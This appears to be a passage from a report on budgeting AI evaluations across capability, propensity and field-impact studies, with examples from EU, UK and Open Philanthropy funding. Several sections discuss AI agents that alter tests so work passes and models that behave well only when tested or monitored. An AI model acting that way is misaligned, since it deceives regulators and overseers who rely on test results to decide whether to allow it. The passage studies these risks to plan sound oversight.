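The institute can save even more by using published results. If another group has just tested the same ten agents on the same benchmark, the institute can skip most of its $64,000 capability study. It would still have to run the agents itself if the other group locked the test files or didn't publish transcripts.

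### How views about alignment change the division

The best division also depends on how well the institute thinks developers can train models to behave as intended (alignment). The table shows how the budget could be divided under three views of this, using prices from earlier sections and including the $80,000 engineer.

| View | Capability | Propensity | Field impact | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
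| Training reliably produces well-behaved models | $88,000 | $21,000 | $699,000 | $112,000 |
| Bad behaviour is occasional but visible | $64,000 | $600,000 | $139,000 | $117,000 |
| Models may behave well only when tested | $64,000 | $156,000 | $418,000 | $282,000 |

If training reliably works, most of the remaining harm comes from what people ask models to do and from the effects of widespread use, so the institute would keep only the first stage of the propensity study. It would also spend $24,000 on human baselines for ten long tasks, perhaps on skills that attackers could misuse, and pay for both the trial and one firm's records.

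One objection is that someone has to check that training still works, because each new version could behave differently. Suppose the chance that an agent often alters tests is 5% instead of the earlier 40%, and there is still a 50% chance that reviewers usually miss the changes. Finding out for certain whether the agent alters tests is then worth about $1.1 million to the regulator, down from $3 million. Finding out whether reviewers miss the changes is worth nothing by itself, because the chance of harm would be at most 5% and the regulator would allow the agent either way. The field budget should therefore go to harms that well-behaved agents can also cause, such as producing more code than people can review. Misuse also depends partly on a model's propensity to refuse harmful requests.

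If bad behaviour is occasional but visible, propensity tests deserve a larger share of the budget, because evaluators can count cases, compare developers and see whether new versions improve. With $600,000, the institute could test ten models on 900 scenarios with ten runs each and rule out rates above about 0.6 in 1,000 in similar situations. The best argument against this is that visible misbehaviour also appears in ordinary use, and a firm's records cost about $0.56 per change to study and involve no artificial scenarios. But the institute still has to test agents before any firm uses them, when a regulator's decision can prevent the most harm.

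If models may behave well only when tested, more propensity runs buy little. Suppose half of all harmful agents behave perfectly in every test. With a 20% prior, the chance that an agent is harmful after any number of clean runs is still

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80) = 11%

This is above the 9.1% threshold for allowing the agent, so the regulator would restrict it whatever the test found. In this example, even unlimited runs are worth nothing once more than 40% of harmful agents can hide their behaviour.

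The institute would therefore run each of its 300 realistic scenarios only once and study records from three firms. Those records could also mislead, because an agent could behave well whenever it thinks someone is monitoring its real work, and a rare disaster might not occur within the year. Field evidence also arrives after some of the harm has happened. Propensity tests remain useful because an agent that tampers in one gives the regulator a reason to act, although a clean test result is no longer informative.

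The institute doesn't have to choose between these views at the start, because the first stages are useful under all of them. Comparing an agent's tampering rate in tests with its rate in a firm's logs would be especially informative. If the agent tampers much more often at the firm on similar tasks, the institute should stop paying for test runs and find out why.

### What public and philanthropic funders spend

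Real budgets rarely divide neatly into capability, propensity and field impact. In 2025 the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, invited bids for technical help with AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9.08 million. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists amounts for the six lots that add up to the same figure:

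| Lot | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million | 20% |
| Cyberattacks | €2.00 million | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.80 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million | 13% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

These are estimates from before the contracts were awarded. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, gives a slightly higher total of €9.33 million.

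The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives all five risk lots a similar mix of risk workshops, new and existing evaluations, regular briefings, and complex studies on demand. Those studies can include red teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do something harmful. The loss-of-control lot therefore doesn't correspond neatly to propensity, or the sociotechnical lot to field impact, and the amounts don't show how much money each kind of measurement will get.

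The budgets are also modest given how long the projects run. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes three years of work on the first lot by three organisations and three subcontractors. If the contract is worth the estimated €1.8 million, that comes to €600,000 a year. Another laboratory trial like the $1.9 million one with beginners would use most of the contract's total value. *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (Technopolis Group, 2026) also gives a three-year period for the sociotechnical work. The cyber work seems to have been slower to start, since *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the choice of a consortium only in November 2026.

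British spending is also hard to separate into the three kinds of measurement. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the Systemic Safety programme began with £4 million and would grow to £8.5 million. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* says the programme's first 20 projects received up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. Some of that research may measure AI's effects in the world, but some may develop protections instead. The institute's larger Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. That fund shouldn't count as a measurement budget, because the institute's *The Alignment Project* says it pays for ways to reduce risks from misaligned systems.

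One British contract is easier to classify. *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, a notice from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), describes a project of about £950,000 to develop and run evaluations of models' chemical and biological capabilities. That is nearly five times the largest Systemic Safety grant.

Open Philanthropy's funding is the closest example of a budget divided by kind of measurement. Cotra (2023) announced two calls in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, one for benchmarks of AI agents and one for research on the real-world impacts of language models. The benchmark call closed after $25 million in grants. It excluded measurements of models' values or alignment, so it was almost entirely for capability. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on impacts, which covered trials, surveys, interviews and forecasts, closed after $2 million. Capability therefore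 received about 93% of the money, compared with 8% in plan A.

Much of that contrast arises because Open Philanthropy paid people to build new benchmarks, while the institute plans to run existing ones. Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* records a grant of $606,600 for a geopolitical forecasting benchmark, and Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* lists $863,143 for an AI research skills benchmark. To study impacts, Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use* lists $115,887 for surveys and interviews, and Open Philanthropy gave $125,000 for a three-month forecasting project. These four grants may not be typical, but they show that a field study can cost much less than a new benchmark.

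The totals also don't show that Open Philanthropy considered capability measurement 12 times as valuable as impact measurement. It said it was more likely to reject impact proposals because it expected their quality to vary more. A funder can only choose among the proposals it receives, and few researchers may have been ready to run a large trial in 2023.

### Common planning mistakes

| Mistake | Sign in the plan |
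|---|---|
| Comparing prices per observation | The plan prefers $2 rollouts to $300 developer tasks without naming a decision |
| Leaving out staff | The only costs are API charges and participants' pay |
| Leaving out replacement | The plan uses one benchmark for several years and has no money for new tasks |
| Buying precision on an unrealistic test | The number of runs grows, but nobody has compared the transcripts with real work |
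| Dividing the money equally | Each kind of measurement gets a third, whatever its fixed costs |
| Starting with the quickest study | Recruitment for the trial waits for the benchmark results |

An equal division would give the capability study about five times the $64,000 it needs, but would pay for only 32 developers in the trial. The institute would then probably look for ways to spend the extra capability money, and the easiest is to run the same benchmark more times.

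In its call for benchmark proposals, Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that closely matched consequential professional work, even if a benchmark had only ten or twenty of them and each cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. Ranking the proposals by cost per task would have been a mistake, because it would have ruled out those benchmarks.

Staff can be hard to hire even when the budget includes them. Kai Zenner, an adviser at the European Parliament, has warned that EU governments are losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. An institute that budgets $100 an hour should check that it can hire people at that rate before it relies on their work.

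Plans also tend to leave out the cost of checking the methods. DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* records a contract of about £64,000 for an outside review. The institute probably can't afford a review that large, but for $5,000 it could pay two outside experts to spend 25 hours each looking for faults in its design before it recruits the first developer.
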